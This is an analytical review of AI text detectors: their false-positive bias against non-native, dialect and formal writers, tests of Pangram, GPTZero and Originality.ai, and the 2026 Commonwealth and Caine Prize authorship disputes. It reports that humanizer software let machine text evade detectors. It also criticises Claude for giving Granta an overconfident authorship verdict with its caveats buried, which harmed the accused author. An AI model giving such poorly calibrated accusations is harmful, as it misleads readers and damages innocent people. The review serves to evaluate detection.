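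The old false-positive rates are still cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, gives median rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. A median of past experiments can't establish that ratio for the detector a medical school uses now.

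Polishing an essay with a chatbot may now make a non-native writer more likely to be accused of using AI, and the accusation would be partly true. In 2023, Liang and colleagues pointed out the paradox that non-native writers might need AI to avoid false accusations of using it. But in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, polishing human-written abstracts with a chatbot raised their scores on GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT. GPTZero's average score was 20% for abstracts polished with ChatGPT and 56% for those polished with Gemini.

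### Larger tests of open detectors

Researchers without a vendor's cooperation mostly test free detectors, which are often weaker than commercial ones. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison by group, tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them by English learners. The study avoids the worst problem in the 2023 comparison because all the writers were schoolchildren doing similar tasks and the analysis accounted for essay length and perplexity.

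Most of the 16 detectors were more likely to flag English learners, but the effect was usually small. It was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in four, none of which was a good detector. Two of those four ranked human and machine texts worse than chance, including the one with by far the strongest bias against learners. Desklib, the most accurate detector tested, gave learners an average score only 0.001 higher than other students. Across all 16, better detectors tended to be less biased, though the correlation was moderate.

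Stowe and colleagues also report that the problem falls mainly on non-white learners. Seven detectors flagged them significantly more often, while only one did so for white learners. These counts don't show that the risk is seven times greater for non-white learners.

The sample included nearly eight times as many non-white learners as white ones, and a larger group makes a small difference easier to confirm. For economically disadvantaged boys learning English, the most biased detector's excess error was 0.16 if they were non-white and 0.10 if they were white.

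Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, seem to contradict all this, but their accuracy figures mostly measure how well detectors catch machine text. They tested detectors on essays by Asian learners of English. Binoculars, which compares how two language models score the same text, was right about 95% of the time for most learners and 90% for native speakers. These figures combine human essays with machine essays imitating each group, and the machine essays outnumber the human ones twelve to one, so we can learn very little from them about false accusations. Also, only 73 of the 2,569 writers were native speakers.

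*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares documents by non-native writers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors, rather than comparing groups of people. The 135,389 original documents, mostly academic, came from the files of an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Much of that range comes from applying the same cut-off of 0.5 to very different kinds of score, so the absolute rates don't mean much.

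Editing the essays raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Each essay's author and content stayed the same. Whether better English protects a student from a false positive therefore depends on the detector, which students rarely get to choose.

### Is formal English the real problem?

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors are mainly unfair to people who write formal, fluent prose, including native speakers. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, his main test detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native-speaking students. At a stricter threshold, where it still caught 90% of familiar machine text, it flagged 5.5% of those essays and almost none of the learners' exam scripts or dialect writing.

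His explanation uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is if a machine wrote it with how probable it is if a person did. A detector based on perplexity measures something like the first probability and ignores the second. Formal prose is predictable whether a machine or a careful person writes it, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a machine wrote it. Methods that correct for how predictable a passage ought to be, such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did not rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing.

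Smirnov's results also complicate the 2023 explanation. When he corrected the grammar in learners' essays and changed little else, their scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues had improved learners' vocabulary and found that detectors flagged fewer essays. These results can both be true, because a narrow vocabulary makes a text more predictable and mistakes make it less predictable. If that is right, the learners most at risk of a false flag are those who write correct sentences with common words, which is roughly what English courses teach.

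Smirnov goes further and argues that no detector can both recognise text from unfamiliar models and treat formal writers fairly, because detectors rely on predictability for both. He found no exception among 56 public detectors. His claim is hard to extend to every commercial product, given that Masrour and colleagues report a 0.02% false-positive rate for Pangram on English academic writing. The one solution Smirnov allows is training on plenty of labelled formal human prose, and Pangram's training, with its millions of human documents, came close to this.

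Commercial detectors may still respond to formal vocabulary. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that texts with more academic words got higher scores from both Pangram and GPTZero, even after adjusting for length. But the analysis pooled original texts with rewritten ones, so the extra academic words may have come from the rewriting.

### Dialect speakers and autistic writers

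The evidence on dialect is poor. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on African American English, Singaporean English and standard American English, and all four had their highest recall on the standard variety. If recall here means the share of human texts that a detector recognised as human, dialect speakers faced more false flags. But Basu and colleagues say they tested only human-written texts, which would make their precision figures impossible, so it is unclear what the numbers mean. Many of the dialect samples were tweets or chat messages, which are too short for most detectors. The study did not include literary prose in African or Caribbean English, the kind at issue in the later dispute over prize stories.

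Only one study has directly tested a detector on autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically solid but small, and perplexity can't account for it, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity. Chambers and Kelley used an old detector and had to infer who was autistic from where people posted, so the study can't settle whether current detectors treat autistic students such as Newby unfairly.

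Accusations can be unequal for reasons other than detector bias. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which Black teenagers in America were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to report being falsely accused of using AI. Yet the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested tended to flag Black students' essays less often than other students' essays. The survey relied on teenagers' own accounts, but one possible explanation is that teachers were more likely to suspect Black students.

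### Two groups under one threshold

A detector can be equally accurate for two groups and still falsely flag one group's writing much more often. Suppose it scores all texts from group B, human or machine-written, somewhat higher than comparable texts from group A. With the same threshold for both groups, it might falsely flag 1% of group A's human essays and catch 91% of its machine essays, but falsely flag 9% and catch 99% for group B. If half of each group's essays are machine-written, its accuracy is 95% for both.

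Now take 1,000 essays from each group, of which 100 are machine-written.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written essays falsely flagged, of 900 | 9 | 81 |
| Machine-written essays caught, of 100 | 91 | 99 |
| Flags that are right | 91% | 55% |

Honest writers in group B are nine times as likely to be accused. If they make up a tenth of all honest writers, the detector's overall false-positive rate is 1.8%, and a school that sees only this figure has no reason to suspect a problem.

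Raising the threshold for everyone until group B's false-positive rate falls to 1% creates a different inequality. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the detector still catches 91% of group B's machine essays but only about 64% of group A's, so it misses group A's four times as often. Smirnov proves more generally that when a detector relies on a single measure of predictability, moving the threshold can redistribute the errors between groups but can't make them equal.

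A separate threshold for each group would solve the problem in this example, since the detector separates human from machine text equally well in both. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that one threshold produced very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text. It recommends separate calibration and testing for groups such as non-native writers, though it did not test them itself. However, a detector given only an essay has no record of the writer's first language, and setting the threshold by nationality would be unfair in its own way.

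A teacher usually knows when a student is writing in a second language, and could give a flag less weight if there were a trustworthy error rate for such students. For most commercial detectors, the only published rates come from the vendors, and for assistants even those seem to be missing. The human texts in the 2023 tests of chat models were mostly professional journalism, and there could be a gap like the one in the table even when the average score on English test sets is strong, as it is in Desai and colleagues' report.

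## Tests of commercial detectors on ordinary, short, edited and imitative text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, at the University of Chicago. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage. For comparison, the study included a free detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output.

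With every threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the machine passages, depending on the model, and GPTZero between 0.3% and 3%. Originality.ai missed 3% of Gemini's passages but 37% of Claude Opus 4's. The free detector flagged 95% of the human passages, so a university can learn very little about commercial detectors from bad results with old open ones.

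Jabarian and Imas also found the threshold that gave each detector the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate in each genre. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the share of machine text missed for the model that was hardest to detect.

| Genre (average words) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
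| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Blog posts (199) | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| News articles (460) | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Résumés (790) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Novel excerpts (967) | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |

Most of the errors are in the short reviews. About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words. On those, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of each. GPTZero also missed a fifth of the very short restaurant reviews that Gemini wrote. Originality.ai returned a length error instead of a verdict for some of these passages.

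In a few ways, the test makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. Jabarian and Imas chose the best thresholds on the same texts they then scored. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and no ordinary user would know to set these values. Half the human corpus is old novels. Some have no full stops, and a detector could have told these from machine prose by punctuation alone. One of the short machine texts printed in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke, which anyone could recognise as machine-written.

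### Choosing the false-positive rate first

A score of 0.5 can mean different things on different detectors, so comparing them at the same threshold is unfair. Jabarian and Imas therefore fix the false-positive rate first, as testers often do, but they let the institution that will use the detector choose the rate. They use the term "policy cap" for the highest rate the institution can tolerate.

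With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, Pangram missed at most 0.3% of any model's passages, GPTZero 3% and Originality.ai 14%. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram's results hardly changed, Originality.ai missed up to 23%, and GPTZero missed every machine-written passage. GPTZero had given about 14 human-written passages scores near the top of its scale, so its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

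To set the cap, an institution has to decide how many false accusations it will accept. A university that checks 30,000 honest essays a year accepts up to 300 false flags with a cap of 1%, and 30 with a cap of 0.1%. A website that only moves suspicious reviews down the page could accept the higher rate. But nobody can verify a very strict cap on a small sample. Jabarian and Imas tried caps as strict as one false flag in 10,000, but they had only 1,992 human passages. Pangram flagged none of those passages at the 0.5 threshold, yet its true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 0.15%.

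### Imitations of a particular author

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test on the June 2026 versions of the detectors and added a harder kind of machine text. The human text was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022 and divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from simple requests and another 297 imitating the human authors from samples of their writing.

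| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Plain machine passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The three detectors caught almost all the plain machine text and at least 95% of the imitated fiction. They did much worse on scientific prose. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, though with so few passages the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Epoch AI's count of misses includes imitations that Pangram and GPTZero called "Mixed". If those count as catches, Pangram missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%.

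Imitation weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a flag. A flag from Pangram is still strong evidence, because imitation doesn't change how often Pangram wrongly flags human passages. But if one scientific text in ten were an imitation of this kind, about 3% of the texts that Pangram cleared would be machine-written, compared with close to zero if the machine text were plain.

Sixteen of the 19 human texts that Originality.ai wrongly flagged were fiction, about a tenth of all the human fiction in the test. In the Chicago test, it had flagged almost none of the old novels. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that an earlier Authors Guild test also found that Originality.ai reliably recognised human writing. A low error rate on one kind of fiction therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

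The zero error rates for Pangram and GPTZero should also be read with some caution. No errors in 495 independent passages would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%, and these passages were not independent, because each author supplied five. The authors were also well known and had plenty of writing freely available online, so a detector may have been trained on some of it, which would not be true of a student's essay.

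### Human abstracts that a model has polished

Jabarian and Imas thought a school could use a strict cap to allow for grammar tools, because a cautious detector would be unlikely to flag lightly edited work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the August 2026 study that linked academic vocabulary to higher scores, gives reason to doubt this.

The study used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013 to 2015 and others from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract and separately wrote a new one from the body of the article. Pangram and GPTZero then scored all three versions, with 0.5 as the threshold.

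| Share flagged | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by Gemini, 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Polished by Gemini, 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |
| Newly written by Gemini, both periods | 97% | 85% |

Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged from 85% to 80%. Both detectors flagged polished abstracts less often than newly written ones, but an author whose journal or university permits such polishing would still face a high risk of being flagged.

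These flags are correct about the wording, because Gemini reworded the abstracts. The polishing was heavier than the study's term "light refine" implies. The prompt asked for better prose with at least some changes and didn't limit Gemini to correcting grammar, so a tool that only fixes commas may set off far fewer flags.

Pangram flagged 27% of the recent original abstracts in theology and only 2% of those in chemistry, which the study treats as a sign that detectors are uneven between fields. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it should have flagged some of them if it tended to mistake theological prose for machine prose. A likelier explanation is that many of the recent theology abstracts were written with a model's help, though the study has no record of which ones were.

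People who want to hide machine writing can also buy software that rewrites it. After one such program had rewritten the machine passages in the Chicago test, Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. The August 2026 study used a different program, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the machine-polished and machine-written abstracts. A detector's resistance to one program is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to another. This is also unfair to honest users, because a detector may flag a student who openly polished an essay with AI while clearing one who paid to disguise a machine-written essay.

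### When a text is too short to judge

Many detectors average a score over the tokens (words or word fragments) in a text. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, just as ten coin tosses come out lopsided more often than a thousand. Scores for human-written texts therefore spread out as the texts get shorter, and more of them cross a threshold chosen for long texts.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (published in November 2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose that a threshold lies z standard deviations above the average human score for texts of n₀ tokens. For texts of n tokens, if the average human score stays the same,

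$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1-\Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to z = 2.33. At a quarter of the length the square root is one half, the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the false-positive rate is 12%.

Real detectors don't all behave this way. When its threshold was set to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), Binoculars flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens. A simpler detector, which scores text by how probable its words are, flagged only 1%, because its average score for human text fell as texts got shorter, but it also missed nearly all the machine text.

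The study's remedy is to set a separate threshold for each length and to withhold the verdict where the detector is too weak. It works like this:

1. Divide texts into groups by length. The study used 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens.
2. For each length, score a large set of texts known to be human and choose a threshold that about 5% of them exceed. With 1,000 human texts, the threshold is the 951st score from the bottom.
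3. Score a set of texts known to be machine-written, of the same length, and measure how many exceed that threshold. This is the detection rate at that length. Because it is only an estimate, calculate a 95% confidence interval and take the upper end.
4. Compare that upper end with a minimum detection rate chosen in advance. If it is below the minimum, answer "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the group.
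5. Otherwise, score the new text and call it machine-written if it exceeds the threshold for its length.

The decision to abstain depends only on the text's length, not its score. If it also depended on the score, the 5% false-positive rate might no longer hold for the texts that receive a verdict.

Separate thresholds kept the average false-positive rate at 5% at every length, as intended. But even Binoculars, the best of the three detectors, caught only 11% of machine texts at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. When the rule required a detection rate of at least 80%, no detector could answer at any length. Lowering the minimum to 50% allowed only Binoculars to answer, and only at 200 tokens. The study estimates that the word-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts.

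All three detectors were open. Pangram, a commercial detector, did far better on texts under 50 words in the Chicago tests, so the same rule might let it give a verdict where Binoculars has to abstain. The 5% rate also holds only for the whole mixture of human texts. At 50 tokens, the word-probability detector flagged 13% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

The minimum detection rate is also an odd basis for abstaining if the worry is false accusations. At 200 tokens, a flag from Binoculars has a likelihood ratio of about 12 (59% divided by 5%), which is too weak to justify a penalty. An institution could account for this by choosing different minimums, or different false-positive rates, for different uses. The study recommends against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

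### A limit on every detector

Some of these failures might disappear with better detectors. But Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that how well even the best possible detector can perform is limited by how much human and machine texts differ.

They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 1/2 and a flawless one has 1. They measure the difference between the two kinds of text by the *total variation distance*, or TV. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines it as the largest gap in probability over any event. In other words, take any property that a text can have, find how probable it is in machine text and in human text, and subtract. TV is the biggest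 gap that any property gives. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

Whether a detector flags a text is a property of that text, so the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of detection rate against false-positive rate, the best possible curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. AUROC is the area under the curve. The area above the best possible curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the expression above.

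If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% at that rate, TV has to be at least 0.89.

Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose, because there are far too many possible texts. But the inequality also lets a detector's results set a lower bound on TV. Pangram caught 90% of Epoch AI's imitations and flagged no human passages, so TV between those two kinds of text was probably close to 0.9 or higher. For the scientific imitations, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only about 0.75. Imitation may well have brought the texts closer, but at 500 words they were still far apart.

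Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV for one text doesn't make detection hopeless, because a judge may have many texts from the same source. If 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts have some trait, and they differ in nothing else, TV is 0.2. A judge who has 25 texts, all by a person or all by a machine, and guesses "machine" if at least 13 have the trait will be right about 85% of the time in either case. TV between batches of 25 is therefore 0.69, and the upper limit on AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.95.

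If the two kinds of text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of them approaches 1 as the number of texts grows. A longer text helps in the same way because it contains more sentences to compare. The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the TV between single texts, so a judge needs about four times as many when that distance is halved.

This reply is mathematically right and suits the example that Chakraborty and colleagues give, a social media account that may be a bot. It is less useful to a teacher with one suspicious essay, because the student's earlier essays help only if the same source wrote all of them. That assumption fails if the student used a chatbot only once.

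### What one phrase reveals

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder because they assumed that better models would write more like people. Their evidence was a toy dataset and four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which was closest to human text. Later models have moved away from human writing in at least one respect. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the phrase "rather than" appears in research papers on language technology. When models wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, GPT-4o used the phrase about as often as human authors had in 2019, and GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often.

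The phrase appeared in 60 of 200 human papers from 2019 and in all 200 of GPT-6 Sol's versions. Based on that property alone, the TV between the two sets is about 0.7, though it would be somewhat lower if the papers had been the same length. So better models have not been harder to tell from people in every way.

But the phrase is poor evidence that anyone writing now used a model. Papers from 2026 contain it about seven times as often as papers from 2019, and 187 of a sample of 200 used it at least once. Some of those authors surely had help from a model, and others may have picked up the phrase from what they read. GPT-6 Sol still used it about twice as often as the sampled papers did, which gives one occurrence a likelihood ratio of about 2. Claude Opus 5.5 used it no more often than 2026 authors did.

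Zamaraeva and colleagues showed 303 short passages to two researchers who didn't know the study's hypotheses and asked whether a person or a model had written each one. In passages from papers published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, one reader suspected a model in 41% of those with the phrase "rather than" and 21% of those without it. For the other reader, the figures were 24% and 11%. Neither could tell GPT's passages from the 2019 ones better than chance, and they seldom agreed with each other. Two readers are very few, but both suspected a model about twice as often when a 2019 passage contained this common phrase.

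## Granta, the Caine Prize and the stories cleared of AI use

In 2026 two literary prizes, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African Writing, each had to decide whether a winning story was machine-written. Both looked into how the author had worked, cleared the author and upheld the award. The accusers, who had only the published stories, relied on their own judgment of the style, on the detector Pangram and, in the Commonwealth case, on an answer from Claude.

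### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for unpublished fiction. The prize is free to enter, the judging is anonymous, and it drew more than 7,800 entries in 2026. The literary magazine Granta had published the regional winners on its website for over a decade but had no say in choosing them. On 12 May, it published the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad.

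Within a week, people on social media were saying that AI had written it. The writer Nabeel Qureshi posted a Pangram report that scored the story as 100% AI-generated and flagged all twelve of its sections with high confidence (anotherpanacea, *Stylometric Summer?*, 2026). The twelve flags are much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be, because a quirk of style that causes a false positive in one section will probably cause one in the next.

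The Foundation stood by its winners. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Farook (2026), said that running unpublished work through a detector raised problems of consent and ownership, and that until a reliable method existed, the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust". Every shortlisted writer had personally stated that they had not used AI. These assurances were weak evidence, because anyone willing to enter a machine-written story would presumably also deny it.

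Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, then disclosed that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Rausing also quoted part of the end of Claude's answer, which identified two passages that didn't fit the pattern. She wrote that the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism", that perhaps nobody would ever know, and that AI-generated criticism of these writers might reflect AI bias. Granta kept the stories online while the Foundation investigated.

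On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced the result in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. The Foundation had questioned all five regional winners about their creative process and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". It had used no AI tools in the review, again because of consent. Consent is a good reason to keep an author's private drafts out of a detector, but it hardly applies to the five winning stories, which anyone could read on Granta's website.

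Granta ended its partnership with the prize, and on 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he said he completed six or seven drafts. He often dictated to his phone and refined each line before starting the next.

### What Claude's verdict rested on

Rausing published only the conclusion and a few sentences of Claude's answer, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In the published part, Claude cites a morning greeting involving "Zoongie" and a paragraph about an acre of farmland, and anyone with the story can find both and disagree. Claude says they matter because they have an "off-shape specificity that models still struggle to produce unprompted", but offers no evidence in the published extract for this claim about what language models can do.

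Rausing called this ending "a cautious note", but it did little to soften the accusation. Claude's main conclusion was that a person had not written the story alone. The two passages were evidence against "pure AI authorship", which is compatible with that conclusion if the story had mixed authorship. Claude went on to suggest that AI might have been used to elaborate around a human core. To express a real reservation, Claude would have had to explain how a person could have written the whole story, or say how often it makes this judgment about human fiction.

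"Unaided" is also a broad word. Even a writer who dictates to a phone has had help, so the headline could be literally true of someone who had composed every sentence. But most readers would have taken it to mean that Nazir had cheated.

Claude could not know about Nazir's drafts or his dictation. It also could not know who had edited the text before publication or in what order its parts were written, although "elaborate around" implies that the human passages came first. Granta did not give the version of Claude, the full prompt or the number of attempts. If Claude could search the web, it might also have found the accusations, in which case its verdict partly repeated them.

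Later accounts soon left out the two passages. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), a long and sympathetic account of the dispute from the Caribbean, quotes the headline without them. So does the researcher Adam Kucharski in *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, which defends Granta's method. Some accounts did keep Rausing's own doubts. Global Voices quotes her remark that we may never know, and Muir, in *Did AI just win its first literary award?*, quotes her warning about AI bias. If an assistant gives a short, quotable verdict and puts its qualifications several paragraphs later, people will probably repeat only the verdict.

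### Was it reasonable to ask Claude?

n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, sets Granta's question beside the one that Jared Mumm put to ChatGPT about his students' work. Granta did better than that. It asked whether AI had written the story, which doesn't require Claude to recognise its own prose, and it published some of the reasons. (Muir objects that Claude can't say definitively whether Claude wrote a text, which is true but wasn't the question.) It also took no action against Nazir on the strength of the answer, though publishing it did him obvious harm.

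Other critics said that a language model only predicts the next word, and that Granta should have used a classifier trained on human and machine writing. Kucharski thinks this underrates current models. He had GPT-5.5 write ten stories of under 400 words, with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI, and asked Claude five times how likely each was to be machine-written. Claude identified all ten, going by its median answer for each. It also judged ten of Kucharski's own stories, most of them unpublished, to be human. He then had GPT-5.5 rewrite each of those ten to "make it better", and Claude strongly flagged five of the rewrites as machine-written.

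This is encouraging but very little evidence. Even with no false flags among ten stories, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 26%, and one person wrote all ten. Claude also caught only half of the rewritten stories, which are closest to what it thought Nazir's might be. Kucharski noticed that Claude's probabilities kept coming out as 85% or 92%, and suspects that it judged first and then added a number that looked suitable. "Almost certainly" may have come about the same way.

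Tests published later in 2026 by Desai and colleagues give Granta's method much better support, at least for the strongest models on English test sets. They suggest the method was sound, though in May Granta had no measured error rate for Claude on literary fiction. Claude's agreement with Pangram was only partly reassuring, because both judged the same text and a human writer with an unusually machine-like style could mislead both.

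### The Caine Prize

In early October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father who spends his family's money on aquarium fish during hyperinflation. Days later The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara, "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". It reported that Pangram had flagged the entire story except for an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

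Vara combined this with literary criticism, calling the story "bad--maudlin and full of tired tropes" (quoted in allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It*, 2026). But a maudlin story is evidence of AI only if machines write them more often than prizewinning writers do, and nobody has measured that.

The Atlantic's better argument, which it gave NPR for *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), was that Pangram had scored the stories of all 25 previous winners as fully human. The magazine therefore thought it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right about this story.

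Kundizeza denied using AI and said that characters and the setting came from his own life. He also answered the suggestion that the story was too unlike his earlier work. ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) quotes his statement that writers don't work from "a single fixed template" and can improve a great deal in five years. That is a fair answer, because a change of style is much less suspicious after five years of practice than between two essays written a month apart.

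The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and published the result a month later. Reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, which had first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, which records when and how someone worked on a file. The drafts were four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had begun the work in April 2025 and finished it that June, after corresponding at length with the poet whose work inspired the story. The review "found no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI", and the trustees upheld the award.

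The prize also changed its rules for 2027. Publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers must now make a declaration about AI. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for handling them. The declarations can settle in advance what help the prize permits, though they won't stop someone determined to lie.

In another case, NPR reports that the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, investigated the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien in September and dropped his book from their longlist. He too denied using AI.

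### Bias against postcolonial English

Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that "it is racism". Black writers could be falsely accused more often even if the detector is unbiased, because people choose which stories to check. If they are quicker to distrust polished prose by African or Caribbean writers, those writers will receive more of the false flags.

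Readers can also mistake unfamiliar writing for machine writing. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* complains that Nazir's critics lumped real traits of machine prose together with phrases they didn't know. (Claude made the opposite inference about the Zoongie greeting, taking its oddity as a sign of a human author.) Some of the other evidence was also weak. Critics pointed to Nazir's dashes, and Global Voices counted about 28 in 3,385 words, but that count isn't evidence without a comparison to similar human and machine stories. Ilo (2026), in *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, recognised several of the supposed signs of AI as literary devices he liked.

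The stylistic evidence was stronger than a count of dashes, though. O'Sullivan, in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, lists strange pairings of verb and noun such as "eats sound", aphorisms, parable in place of incident, and a serpent image that returns in mirrored form. Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, grants that human literary fiction can have all these traits but finds the combination "unmistakable". O'Sullivan is less sure and accepts that Nazir may have written the story himself.

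In *How to read postcolonial writing* (Africa Is a Country, 2026), the critic Lina Abushouk blames literary taste. In passages that Global Voices quotes, she argues that prestigious institutions have rewarded such a fixed idea of "authentic" postcolonial prose that a language model can reproduce it convincingly. If she is right, a human author's work in that style might look machine-written.

Old prize stories can help test whether a detector mistakes postcolonial fiction for machine prose. Leslie reports that Pangram checked every Commonwealth winner since 2012 and flagged one from 2025 and three from 2026. At five winners a year, it flagged none of the about 65 stories from 2012 to 2024, and a detector that made this mistake should have flagged some of them. Kejera (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* after rereading the winners. They shared features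 such as reflective characters and little plot, but he could hardly call them formulaic.

This is better evidence about Caribbean and African fiction than the studies of non-native English, which mostly tested learners' essays. But with only about 65 stories, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 4.5%, and some of the stories may have been in Pangram's training data. Old stories also don't show how a detector performs on the work of current writers, who may have picked up habits from machine prose.

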